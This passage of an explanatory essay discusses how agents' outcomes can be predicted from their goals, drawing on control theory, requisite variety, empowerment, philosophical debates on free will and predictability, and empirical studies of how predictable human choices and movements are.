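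A third commenter suggested a different test. If you know the probability that a ball will bounce left or right at every pin, you can work out where it will end up. The commenter argued that the probabilities of Kasparov's moves wouldn't be enough to predict the result unless you also knew that he was trying to win. In fact, correct probabilities for both players in every possible position would give the chance of each result, but nobody has them. Yudkowsky's own guesses are the same for both players, so using them to simulate the game would predict a roughly even contest. Knowing that Kasparov wants to win, and is very good at it, makes up for what Yudkowsky doesn't know about the moves.

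A similar objection appears in a later discussion of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in a long series will be close to half. In 1,000 tosses there is about a 95% chance of getting between 469 and 531 heads. The total stays near 500 because random differences mostly cancel out, not because anything steers it there. If somebody swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, the total moves to about 600 and nothing corrects the change.

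### A thermostat can do it too

Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky was making ordinary control theory seem mysterious. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for as long as the heating works, but not when the heating will turn on and off, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. For both the thermostat and Kasparov, the outcome is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it.

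That seems correct, and it means that unpredictable actions can lead to a predictable outcome without intelligence or free will. It also counts against an argument that James reports from the German author Liebmann, who held that a machine can't detect its own errors. Liebmann argued that a slow clock obeys the laws of mechanics as well as a good one does and will never correct itself. That is true of a simple clock, but a thermostat detects that a room is too cold and turns on the heat.

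A little arithmetic shows where the unpredictability goes. Measure everything as a distance from the target, so that an outcome of 0 is perfect. Then

$$\text{outcome} = \text{disturbance} + \text{action}$$

Suppose the action is always −0.9 times the disturbance. If the weather would push the outcome up by 10, the controller pushes it down by 9, and the outcome is 1. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 10 (roughly their typical size), the actions have a standard deviation of 9 and the outcomes a standard deviation of 1.

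If the disturbances follow a bell curve and the forecaster doesn't know them in advance, the uncertainty in each quantity to the nearest whole unit is as follows.

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Forecaster's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with no controller | 10 | 5.4 bits |
| Controller's action | 9 | 5.2 bits |
| Outcome with the controller | 1 | 2.1 bits |

Adding the controller makes the outcome much easier to predict, but it also introduces an action that is almost as unpredictable as the weather. Anyone who could predict the weather could also predict the action, because the controller adds no uncertainty of its own.

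The controller can measure the outcome and push back with nine times the error, without measuring the weather. If the disturbance is 10, the error settles at 1, because a push of −9 cancels all but 1 of it. Choosing the next action from a measurement of the present state is called feedback.

A controller of this kind leaves a tenth of every disturbance uncorrected for as long as the disturbance lasts. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a better one, which keeps changing its action until no error is left. Over 1,000 simulated seconds of smoothly varying random disturbances, the outcome varied 23.2 times less than the disturbance. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, so the action almost exactly opposed the disturbance, although the controller never measured it. The correlation between the action and the outcome was 0.002,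 indistinguishable from zero, even though the action and the disturbance together determined the outcome.

A forecaster with good records of a room's temperature and its heating, but none of the weather, might find no relation between the two and wrongly conclude that the heating does nothing. Opening a window would be a better way to test whether something is controlling the temperature. If the temperature barely drops, something is probably correcting it.

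The same arithmetic also fits some passive objects, however. If you push steadily on a ball in a bowl, it settles a little off centre, and a bowl with steep enough sides could also remove nine-tenths of a disturbance. Kennaway doesn't count the bowl as a control system, because a control system draws on a source of energy to keep a quantity at its target.

A thermostat is also much closer to the filings than Romeo is. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling it to turn on. A person in the same room would put on a jumper, light a fire or go to a friend's house, and so would stay warm in many situations where the thermostat fails.

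### How many different things must the agent be able to do?

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of different responses needed to keep an outcome fixed. Imagine a revolving stage that coasts to a stop after each scene at one of eight evenly spaced marks. The stagehand wants the scenery to face the audience, but the motor can only move the stage by quarter-turns. The stagehand therefore has four responses: leave the stage alone, or turn it by a quarter, a half or three-quarters. These are enough to bring the scenery to the front from four of the marks, but from the other four it will end up at least an eighth of a turn off.

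So eight disturbances and four responses leave two outcomes. No plan could reduce this to one, because the stagehand has to use the same response for at least two of the eight marks, and the same turn from two different marks brings the stage to two different places.

The law depends on that last fact. For any one response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. If the stage had a catch that only let it stop at quarter-turns, the eight disturbances would become four before the stagehand did anything, and four responses would be enough. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of help buffering and writes the law as

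$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where each $V$ is the base-2 logarithm of a number of possibilities: outcomes for $E$, disturbances for $D$ and responses for $R$. $K$ is the reduction due to buffering. Without the catch, $V(E)$ is at least 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 bit, which means two outcomes. With it, $K$ is 1 and the minimum is 0 bits, or a single outcome.

If disturbances are unpredictable and nothing buffers them, an agent can't have both predictable actions and a predictable outcome. As Ashby put it, "only variety can destroy variety". A friend who promised to take the same route to the airport whatever happened would be easy to predict at every junction, but Yudkowsky would miss his flight if there were roadworks on that route.

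### How much must it know?

Having the right response is no use to an agent that doesn't know when it is needed. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out how much difference this makes. They compared controllers that use feedback with controllers that act without looking at the present state. Their main result is that each bit of information about the state lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy:

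$$\Delta H_{\text{feedback}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{feedback}}$ is the entropy the controller removes from the state by using feedback, and $I$ is the information, in bits, it has about the state when it acts. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy it could remove without observing the state, across all possible starting distributions.

Suppose a farmer wants the lamp in her barn to be off. A button in her house turns the lamp off if it is on, and on if it is off. She can't see the barn, and there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. The chance stays at 50% whether or not she presses the button, so she can't reduce her uncertainty without looking.

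Now a neighbour rings to tell her whether the lamp is on. His eyesight isn't great, and he is right 90% of the time whether the lamp is on or off. She presses the button if he says it is on, so the lamp ends up off whenever he is right. This reduces the uncertainty about the lamp's final state from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits. His report also gave her 0.53 bits of information, because it reduced her uncertainty about whether the lamp was on when he rang from 1 bit to 0.47. She has therefore removed as much entropy as the bound allows.

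She can't always do this. Touchette and Lloyd show in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that this kind of controller reaches the bound only in certain cases, such as when the starting states are equally likely or the sensor is perfect. If the farmer's lamp is already off 95% of the time, following her neighbour's advice makes things worse, because the lamp then ends up off only 90% of the time. His report contains about 0.12 bits of information about the lamp, but she has no good way to use it. Even when he says the lamp is on, it is more likely to be off, so she should leave the button alone.

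A proper "off" switch would need no information. She could use it without knowing anything about the lamp and be certain of the result, because it takes both starting states to the same final state. The need for information comes from the push-button, which sends different starting states to different final states. (This is also the condition for Ashby's law.)

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to the equation for the chaotic insect population. Small deviations from the steady population grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which adds $\log_2 1.9 \approx 0.93$ bits of uncertainty. By their reasoning, whoever adjusts the food supply has to gather at least that much information every year to stop the uncertainty from growing.

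As with the boulder, removing entropy doesn't guarantee the outcome you want. Touchette and Lloyd treat it as necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of how badly a controller performs. The paper also applies similar ideas to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

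### Measuring how much an agent could change

Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd bound limit how well an agent can keep an outcome on target. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 of how many different outcomes it could choose between, called empowerment. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it measures how much influence an agent has on its surroundings, and how much of that influence it can perceive. The formula is

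$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and $S'$ is the later state as its sensors register it. $I(A; S')$ is how much, in bits, knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that later state. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions. If the agent's actions make no difference, its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can reliably bring about any one of $N$ distinguishable states, its empowerment is $\log_2 N$ bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) sets out.

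The woman with the crowbar can send the boulder left or right, and succeeds 95% of the time. Her empowerment over which way it goes is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. Learning which way she wanted it to go reduced the geologist's uncertainty by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.29. The two match because the geologist thought both goals equally likely, and those probabilities give the maximum in the formula. With other probabilities, the reduction would be smaller. It can't exceed her empowerment as long as her goal affects the boulder only through what she does.

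An agent's empowerment over an outcome limits how much a forecaster can gain by learning what the agent wants. A hiker who can't move a four-tonne boulder has no empowerment over it, so knowing where he wants it to go doesn't help a geologist predict where it will end up.

Empowerment depends on the actions an agent could take, whether or not it ever takes them, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses. It therefore doesn't predict what the agent will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about the probabilities that give the maximum, which are used to score the agent's situation, not to model its behaviour. The woman with the crowbar has the same empowerment whether she likes the boulder where it is or is desperate to move it.

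The number also depends on how far ahead one looks and what one measures. Yudkowsky's friend can reach a few streets in one minute and almost anywhere in the city in an hour. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for an agent that cares about only part of the future state. If the woman cares about the boulder's exact resting place, not just whether it is on the left or right, her empowerment can't be lower, because the exact place determines the side. It will be higher if she can aim for particular spots.

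### When these forecasts go wrong

Forecasting from an agent's goal fails badly when the forecaster is mistaken about the goal. Suppose Kasparov is playing chess with a six-year-old and wants her to enjoy herself. An onlooker who assumes he is playing to win will be very confident that he will, and quite possibly wrong, whereas someone who has never heard of him might give the child a fair chance of winning.

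Being wrong about an agent's goal makes a forecast worse as the agent becomes more capable, which matters especially when the agent is more capable than its forecaster. Suppose the geologist is certain that the woman wants the boulder to go left, but she actually wants it to go right. A forecast can be scored by its surprise, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. An even guess between two results always scores 1 bit. If the woman succeeds only 60% of the time, the geologist gives left a 60% chance and has an average surprise of about 1.1 bits, barely worse than guessing. If she succeeds 95% of the time, the geologist gives left a 95% chance and the average rises to about 4.1 bits.

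Even when a forecaster knows an agent's goal, the agent may not be able to achieve it. Yudkowsky would presumably like to beat Kasparov at chess, but he would probably lose. A forecaster also needs to notice when the agent is missing an important fact. Someone who knew only that Romeo loved Juliet and was good at climbing walls might have predicted a happy marriage. But Romeo hears that Juliet is dead when she has only taken a sleeping potion, so he poisons himself beside her. Similarly, a friend who is mistaken about which airport your flight leaves from will drive you to the wrong one, however well they drive.

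Other agents can also make an outcome harder to predict. Mr. G wants to win as much as Kasparov does, and Yudkowsky can predict the result only because he thinks Kasparov is the better player. If Kasparov played an equally good opponent, Yudkowsky could know what both players wanted and how strong they were and still have little idea who would win.

An opponent can choose disturbances that are harder to correct than random ones. If a revolving stage stops at random and its motor only makes quarter-turns, the stagehand can get the scenery to face the audience half the time. A saboteur who knows the motor's limit can stop the stage every night at one of the four marks from which quarter-turns never bring the scenery to the front.

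## Must a free choice be unpredictable?

A friend driving you to the airport could turn round and go home, but you still expect to catch your flight. Some people feel a conflict here, because the more easily others can predict your choice, the less it seems to be your own. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) traces the conflict to the idea of free will itself, which combines freedom with control. Freedom suggests that nobody could know in advance what you will do, while control suggests that your actions follow reliably from your intentions.

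### Guards, eclipses and soft drinks

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748), imagined a prisoner without money or influence. If he wants to escape, he works on the walls and bars, because he thinks the jailer is even less likely to give way. When the guards lead him to the scaffold, he expects to die, and he is as sure that they will stay loyal as that the axe will work. He predicts a connected sequence of people's choices and physical events, and he is no less sure of the choices.

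Hume also wrote that if an honest, rich and close friend visited him, he would no more expect the friend to stab him for his silver inkstand than he would expect his solid new house to fall down. He acknowledged that the friend might go mad, just as an earthquake might destroy the house.

None of this threatened liberty as Hume defined it, which is "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". The friend has that power because he would leave the inkstand alone if he chose to, and would take it if he chose to. Hume also had an answer for anyone who tries to prove their freedom by suddenly doing something odd. The wish to prove it is itself a motive, and an onlooker could often have seen it coming. (Whether someone can defeat a forecast that they have been shown is a separate problem.)

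Immanuel Kant went further in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), writing that if we knew all of a person's motives and everything that would act on them, we could calculate the person's future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still say that the person was free. But Kant didn't accept Hume's kind of liberty. He asked how a thief can be free if earlier causes made the theft inevitable, and he thought it was an evasion to answer that the causes were inside the thief. His own answer was that cause and effect govern people only as they appear in time, and that the free self is outside time. Anyone who finds this hard to believe needs another reason to accept Kant's claim that a person can be both predictable and free.

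John Stuart Mill observed in *A System of Logic* (1843) that we don't feel any less free when people who know us well are sure how we will act. We may even be offended if they aren't sure. For example, most of us would probably be insulted to learn that a friend had hidden the silver before our visit.

List explains why this kind of predictability is harmless. He doesn't like alcohol, so he always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because he chooses for reasons they understand. If he developed a taste for wine and told them, both his order and their prediction would change. They could predict just as reliably that a man who has just been pushed off a pier will get wet, but that prediction would be the same whatever the man wanted.

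This seems to settle the matter for everyday forecasts. Some defenders of free will even think it requires predictability. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) bases its account on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that genuine free will requires a high degree of determinism, and that our actions over a few seconds are probably quite predictable.

### What if a machine could predict everything you do?

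In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines a machine that gives accurate probabilities for all of Alice's future choices and whose record she can check afterwards. Aaronson grants that free will isn't the same thing as unpredictability, and that people are obviously somewhat predictable, since advertisers would otherwise have nothing to exploit. But if such a machine existed, he finds it hard to see why anyone would still say that Alice had free will, because we would fully understand what made her choose as she did.

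Aaronson therefore distinguishes weak compatibilists, who think that Alice can be free in a world that runs entirely on impersonal laws, from strong compatibilists, who think that she can be free even if somebody builds the machine. He accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one.

He also doesn't think ordinary randomness would help her. Nobody can predict when a radioactive nucleus will decay, but physicists can give exact odds for it, and nobody thinks the nucleus has free will. Suppose a robot makes some of its decisions using random numbers from decaying nuclei. If an engineer replaced the nuclei with a program that produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, it would be strange to say the robot had lost its free will.

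Aaronson thinks that free will requires "Knightian" unpredictability (after the economist Frank Knight), meaning uncertainty that nobody can reliably express in probabilities. Almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but people don't agree on the chance that humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years. A forecaster facing Knightian uncertainty might give a range, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a homeowner will default on a mortgage, and refuse to narrow it. The entropy formula then also gives a range, from 0.47 to 0.88 bits.

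Some statisticians reply that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, because we can find the odds anyone assigns to an event by offering them bets. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that rational people who start from different assumptions may never agree on the odds.

It is harder to say where this kind of uncertainty could come from if physical laws govern the brain. Aaronson suggests, though he says he is sceptical of the idea himself, that it comes from the state in which the universe began. Under quantum mechanics, nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it reveals only part of its information and disturbs the rest. So some details could have survived from the beginning of the universe without anyone being able to learn them. If a brain magnified one of those details into a decision, no machine, however advanced,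 could give odds for that decision beforehand. Scientists would refute this idea if they learned to predict a brain as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator.

Even if the physics is right, it isn't clear why Alice would need it to choose freely. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that she will visit her sister in hospital, by working out how much she cares about her. Her reasons still make the difference to what she does, as they would without the machine. The visit would be no more her own if nobody could assign it a probability. Aaronson's best argument is that a perfect predictor of Alice would in effect be a second Alice, and that we would then have no good way to say which was the real one. That would be a serious puzzle about who she is, but it is a poor reason to conclude that neither of them is choosing, because the second Alice would also be choosing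 to visit her sister because she cares about her.

So List and Aaronson disagree about less than it first appears. Both can accept that List's friends know what he will drink. They differ over a machine that nobody has built and that Aaronson thinks may be physically impossible.

### Is agency just what we can't predict?

A more radical suggestion is that something is an agent only from the point of view of an observer who can't explain its behavior. People whose computer misbehaves may feel that it has a mind of its own, while the programmer who wrote the software sees a bug. A strong chess player who can foresee all her friends' replies may feel that she is playing against a machine, and a grandmaster may feel the same about her. A sufficiently intelligent observer might see all of us as machines.

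Dice are a problem for this view because they are unpredictable, and hardly anyone thinks they are agents. Its defenders can answer that we can forecast dice by giving the odds, and that they mean a stronger kind of unpredictability, close to Aaronson's Knightian unpredictability, in which we can't make any useful forecast at all. But that answer doesn't help with the chess player. Her friends seem mechanical because they make the same mistakes every time. If she could predict their moves because they always found the best one, she would probably think they were good at chess.

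The suggestion also conflicts with how people usually recognise agents. If a tornado followed you, turning whenever you turned, you would start to suspect that something was steering it, because you could now predict where it would go. (You might be wrong, for example if your movements were disturbing the air and drawing it along.) Dennett, whom List quotes on this, counted anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system. That makes one kind of predictability the test for agency. A programmer who writes a simulated creature that hunts for food can know exactly how it works and still reasonably say that it is looking for food.

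There is some truth in the suggestion, though. List denies that thermostats have free will, but he would attribute it to a system if explaining that system mechanically was practically infeasible, and what is feasible depends on who is explaining. An observer who could follow every particle in a human body might not need to mention choices to explain what the person does. List replies that needing to explain something as an agent is evidence that it is one, not what makes it one, just as having a driving licence is evidence that you can drive. On that view, the person could still be an agent even if the observer didn't need to explain them as one.

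### The luck objection

The arguments so far are about whether predictability takes freedom away, but the luck objection is about whether unpredictability does, at least when it comes from real chance in the agent's decision.

Suppose that the woman with the crowbar has promised her neighbour that she will move the boulder today. It is raining and she would rather stay in. At noon she decides to go. According to the simple libertarian theory, her reasons caused this decision but left, say, a 30% chance that she would decide to stay in. The objection then goes as follows:

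1. Since nothing before noon settled what she would do, there is a possible world exactly like ours until noon in which she decides to stay in.
2. Her values, reasons and character up to noon are the same in both worlds.
3. So nothing about her explains why she goes in one world and stays in the other.
4. The difference is therefore a matter of luck.
5. She can't be responsible for a decision if only luck made the difference.

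Hume made a similar point about blame. He argued that if an action doesn't come from anything lasting in a person's character, we can't learn anything about the person from it, and they are as innocent after the worst crime as on the day they were born.

Some libertarians reject the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that her promise made her more likely to go and explains her going if she goes, and that her dislike of rain explains her staying in if she stays. These reasons do explain each decision, and they show that neither would be a random twitch. But the promise and the rain were present in both worlds, so it is less clear that they explain why she made one decision and not the other.

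The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that if she has spent years keeping small promises, she is partly responsible for the chance of her going being 70% and not 20%. Those earlier choices also involved luck, as did the ones before them, back to early childhood. Mele thinks the objection is much weaker there, because we hold small children only slightly responsible for anything. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would snatch it. This is a plausible account of how responsibility could build up, but it depends on the first small amount being compatible with luck, which the objection denies.

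### Kane's two efforts

Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, thinks that proponents of the luck objection overlook how hard people try. A man who hits a glass table to break it may well be responsible if it breaks, even if that was a matter of chance, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. In the same way, the woman may be trying to make herself keep her promise, and if she then decides to go, she has succeeded too.

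This doesn't cover the case in which she stays in. Kane therefore proposes that someone torn between two options makes two efforts at once, one towards each. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

Critics reply that trying to make two incompatible decisions hardly seems rational. They add that the man is to blame for the broken table only because he swung at it freely. The woman's efforts would therefore have to be free too, and Kane needs to explain what makes them free without appealing to further efforts. He says that their freedom comes partly from her earlier free choices, but the same problem then arises for the earliest of those choices. The encyclopedia concludes that the efforts don't seem to help with the problem of luck, and that a simpler theory without them may do just as well.

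Even Kane's libertarian theory allows a free choice to be completely predictable, because it doesn't require every free choice to be undetermined. If a woman's character makes it certain that she will keep her promise, she can still be responsible for keeping it, as long as undetermined choices earlier in her life helped to form that character.

### The agent as the cause

Other libertarians answer the luck objection by saying that the woman herself explains her decision, because she causes it. On their view, this isn't just another way of saying that her beliefs and desires cause it. They hold that events before noon leave both options open, and that she settles which one happens.

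The same objection can be raised here, because there is a world exactly like ours until noon in which she causes the other decision. Supporters of agent causation answer that this difference isn't luck, because it consists in her using her free will differently. That is a good answer if exercising free will means causing a decision in this way, but it offers little reason for a critic who doubts this to change their mind.

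Many philosophers also find it mysterious that a person could cause something without events inside the person causing it. Some now argue that all causes are things rather than events, including the Sun and electrons, so people are no exception. This makes agent causation less strange but also less special, because an electron might then settle what it does in the same sense as a person.

### Chance before the decision

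Two-stage models move chance from the decision to the deliberation before it. Dennett sketched one in 1978, and Mele developed another in detail. In Mele's version, chance can affect which thoughts occur to someone during deliberation, but their judgement about what is best can then determine the decision.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the woman will remember, while thinking it over, that children walk home along the road below the boulder. She will certainly go if she remembers and certainly stay in if she doesn't. A second woman, by contrast, always remembers the children and always concludes that she should go, but still has a 30% chance of deciding to stay in.

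An observer who knows these odds but can't read minds can predict both women equally well. Each has a 70% chance of going, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. But the first woman always does what she thinks best given what has occurred to her, and the second fails to do so 30% of the time. If the observer could ask each woman at the last moment what she thought best, he could predict the first with certainty but would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the second.

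So two-stage models seem to deal well with the worry about control at the moment of decision, but they have trouble satisfying libertarians. The first woman didn't choose whether the children would come to mind, and once they did, her decision was fixed. Libertarians usually say that a decision isn't up to you if something outside your control fixes it. Aaronson's robot raises another difficulty. If chance only varies which thoughts turn up, a deterministic process that looks random could presumably do it just as well, and free will wouldn't need determinism to be false.

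Nobody knows whether the brain contains chance in any of the places where these theories require it. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and according to the encyclopedia, our present understanding of the brain gives little evidence either way.

### Three things that can come apart

Much of the argument is easier to follow if we separate three questions about a process: whether its past fixes what it does, whether people can predict it in practice, and whether anyone or anything controls it. The answer to one doesn't settle the others.

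| Example | Does the past fix it? | Can outsiders predict it? | Is it under control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed box of cogs | Yes | No | No |
| A chess program's moves against a beginner | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thermostat on a day with known weather | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The share of a lump of radium that decays in a century | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing between two ditches with a Geiger counter | No | No | Yes |
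| Keeping a promise, on the simple libertarian theory | No | Yes | Yes |

*Free Will and Physics* describes a machine that makes a decision whenever somebody puts in a coin. It has ten cogs with ten gear ratios each, giving ten billion possible internal states, so an observer who can't see inside is unlikely to predict its decisions. Someone who knew the design and could see the cogs would predict every decision correctly. *Unpredictability is perfectly possible in a deterministic universe* (2022) argues that quantum theory can be deterministic and still leave events unpredictable. It also denies that free will requires unpredictability.

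The radium is the reverse case. On the usual interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when each nucleus will decay, but there are so many nuclei that the total number of decays is easy to forecast.

Chance can play a part in a decision without reducing any control that the agent cares about. Suppose there is a ditch on either side of the boulder, and the woman is equally happy with both. She decides to take the left one if the Geiger counter clicks in the next second and the right one if it doesn't. Nobody could have known which ditch she would pick, but she was never going to choose the road. She lost control in the earlier example because chance could lead her to do something she thought was worse.

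People who connect freedom with unpredictability tend to leave out the case of the promise. A libertarian can say that the woman could have stayed in, and that nothing in the past ruled it out, while putting the chance at one in a thousand. Her neighbour's uncertainty would then be about 0.01 bits, and he could safely park under the boulder's old path tomorrow.

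## How predictable are people in practice?

Nobody has built Aaronson's perfect prediction machine, but researchers have tried to predict which button people will press, where they will be in an hour, what grades they will get and what they will choose in psychology experiments. The results vary widely. Guessing where someone will be at ten on a Tuesday morning is fairly easy, but predicting a child's grades at fifteen from the first nine years of their life is very hard.

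### Pressing a button

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported that brain scans could predict a free choice several seconds before the person was aware of making it. People lay in a scanner and watched a letter on a screen change every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then picked out the letter they had seen when they decided. In 88.6% of cases, their answer put the decision within a second of the press.

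Soon (2017) explains in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* that the team screened 36 people, scanned 14 and analysed the results of 12. The team picked people who used each hand about equally often without being told to, so blind guessing should be right half the time.

A program then looked for patterns of blood flow that differed between left and right presses. The team trained it on nine sessions and tested it on a tenth. In a region behind the forehead, the patterns partly indicated the choice seven seconds before people were aware of deciding. Blood flow lags behind brain activity, so the activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds before they were aware.

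The accuracy was only about 60%, though. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time about a choice between two buttons still has 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. For each session, the researchers combined the scans for all the left presses into one pattern and those for all the right presses into another, and the program had to say which was which. Predicting a single press from one scan would presumably be harder.

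The same group found similar results in two later experiments. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the button task with a more powerful scanner. In 2013, the group asked people to choose between adding and subtracting two numbers. According to Soon, the accuracy was around 60% across all three studies.

Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, objected that 50% was the wrong baseline. People can choose two options equally often and still be predictable, because they switch between them too often. In the paper's example of ten choices, five of each kind, guessing from the previous choice can be right 65% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the guesser has already seen the whole sequence. When Lages and Jaworska ran two such tasks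 without a scanner, a program given only the previous response predicted the next one 61.6% of the time in one task and 64.1% in the other.

The scanner did no better than the simple rule of always betting that a person will switch options. People who try to produce a random sequence of two options switch about 60% of the time, so that bet is right about 60% of the time.

Soon and colleagues had checked that no information carried over from one press to the next, and Soon maintains in his thesis that the signals don't encode the previous decision. Lages and colleagues doubt that such checks are enough. In the adding and subtracting study, for example, the accuracy fell back to 50% between choices, but the brain might still use its memory of the last choice when preparing the next one. Lages and colleagues recommend separately analysing the choices that follow each type of response. If the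 scans could still predict better than chance which presses followed a left press, they would provide information that the previous press doesn't.

### Has the brain already decided?

Even if the signals are real, it is disputed whether they count against free will. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet found brain activity a few hundred milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* replies that this activity was general preparation for a movement and did not settle which movement people would make. It admits that the newer studies seem designed to block this reply, because they predict which button people choose. But it argues that these studies still give no good reason to doubt a libertarian account of "torn" decisions, in which the options tie for best.

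An accuracy of 60% has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps the brain settles the choice seven seconds ahead, but the scanner detects it poorly because it measures blood flow in three-millimetre cubes. Or perhaps the early activity is a slight leaning towards one hand, which the person often doesn't follow. *Free will debates* also notes that the activity can be interpreted in more than one way. In a press release that Medical Xpress (2008) reposted, the researchers said they didn't know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a choice that the brain had prepared.

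Whichever interpretation is right, the task is an odd way to study free will. Nothing depended on which button people pressed, and the instructions told them not to plan or follow a pattern. By contrast, someone deciding whether to keep a promise has reasons on each side, and an observer who knows those reasons has much better evidence for predicting the choice than a brain scan would provide.

### Guessing the next key

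Machines were predicting pointless choices long before brain scanners did. In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that tried to guess which of two options a player would pick next. It sorted the player's behaviour into eight situations, depending on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched in between. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

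In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, Aaronson describes trying something similar with his students at Berkeley. They typed "f" or "d" as unpredictably as they could, and a simple program guessed each next letter from the patterns in what they had already typed. The program was right between 70% and 80% of the time, and Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, although he had written it.

Without any information about the students' brains, the program was 70% accurate, which reduced the uncertainty about each binary choice from 1 bit to 0.88 bits. This is about four times the reduction that 60% accuracy gives.

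The program predicted one student's typing correctly only half the time. When the others asked how he did it, he said that he "just used his free will", but flipping a coin to choose each key would have given the same result. He may have been unusually good at ignoring what he had just typed, or he may have been following a rule too complicated for the program to detect.

### Where people will be

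A widely quoted figure suggests that people are 93% predictable. It comes from a 2010 study in which Chaoming Song and colleagues used mobile-phone records to work out how regular people's movements are. The data covered 50,000 users for three months, according to *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018). Each record showed which phone tower had handled a call, so a "location" was the area around a tower.

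The 93% is an upper bound, and no program had to achieve it. Song's team divided each person's time into intervals and estimated the entropy of the resulting sequence of locations, based on how well it could be compressed. A life that goes home, work, home, work compresses very well. The team then converted the entropy into the highest accuracy that any forecaster could reach from the same history, using a result called Fano's inequality:

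$$S = H(\Pi) + (1 - \Pi)\log_2(N - 1)$$

Here $S$ is the person's entropy in bits, $N$ is the number of places they visit, $\Pi$ is the highest possible accuracy and $H(\Pi)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\Pi$. Suppose a woman uses 50 towers and her entropy is 0.76 bits. Then $\Pi$ is 0.93, because $H(0.93)$ is 0.37 bits and $0.07 \times \log_2 49$ is 0.39 bits, which add up to 0.76. No method that used only her past locations could be more than 93% accurate in the long run, and most would do worse. Someone who had also seen her train tickets could do better, because the bound only covers predictions made from past locations.

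Later researchers found problems with the estimate. Phones reveal their location only when people use them, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that for most users the study only required a known location in at least 20% of the intervals. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that measuring entropy by compression usually gives too high a value when the record is short, which makes the bound too low. At least one team's predictions beat its own estimated bound, which shouldn't be possible with a true upper bound. The team suggested that this happened with people whose habits changed over time.

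Other corrections lower the figure. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) describes a study that counted only the places a person could reach in time. Counting fewer places lowers the bound if the entropy stays the same, because the person must surprise the forecaster more often to produce the same uncertainty. With an entropy of 0.76 bits and only 10 possible places, the bound falls from 93% to about 90%.

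The most important criticism is that people stay where they are most of the time. Imagine an office worker who changes location three times a day. If you guess each hour that she is wherever she was an hour ago, you will be right 21 times out of 24, or 87.5% of the time, without predicting any of her moves. If you guess every five minutes, you will be right about 99% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) therefore ignored how long people stayed in each place and estimated that the next place they moved to could be predicted correctly at most about 71% of the time.

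| Whose movements, or what kind of forecast | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|
| Song's phone users, next time interval | 93% |
| A later re-estimate | 88% |
| Only places within reach | 81–85% |
| People in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake | 85% |
| The next new place, leaving out time spent staying put | about 71% |

Even 71% would be impressive for a choice among dozens of places. The figure for Haiti suggests that people's movements stay fairly regular even after a disaster destroys many of their homes.

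### How a child's life will go

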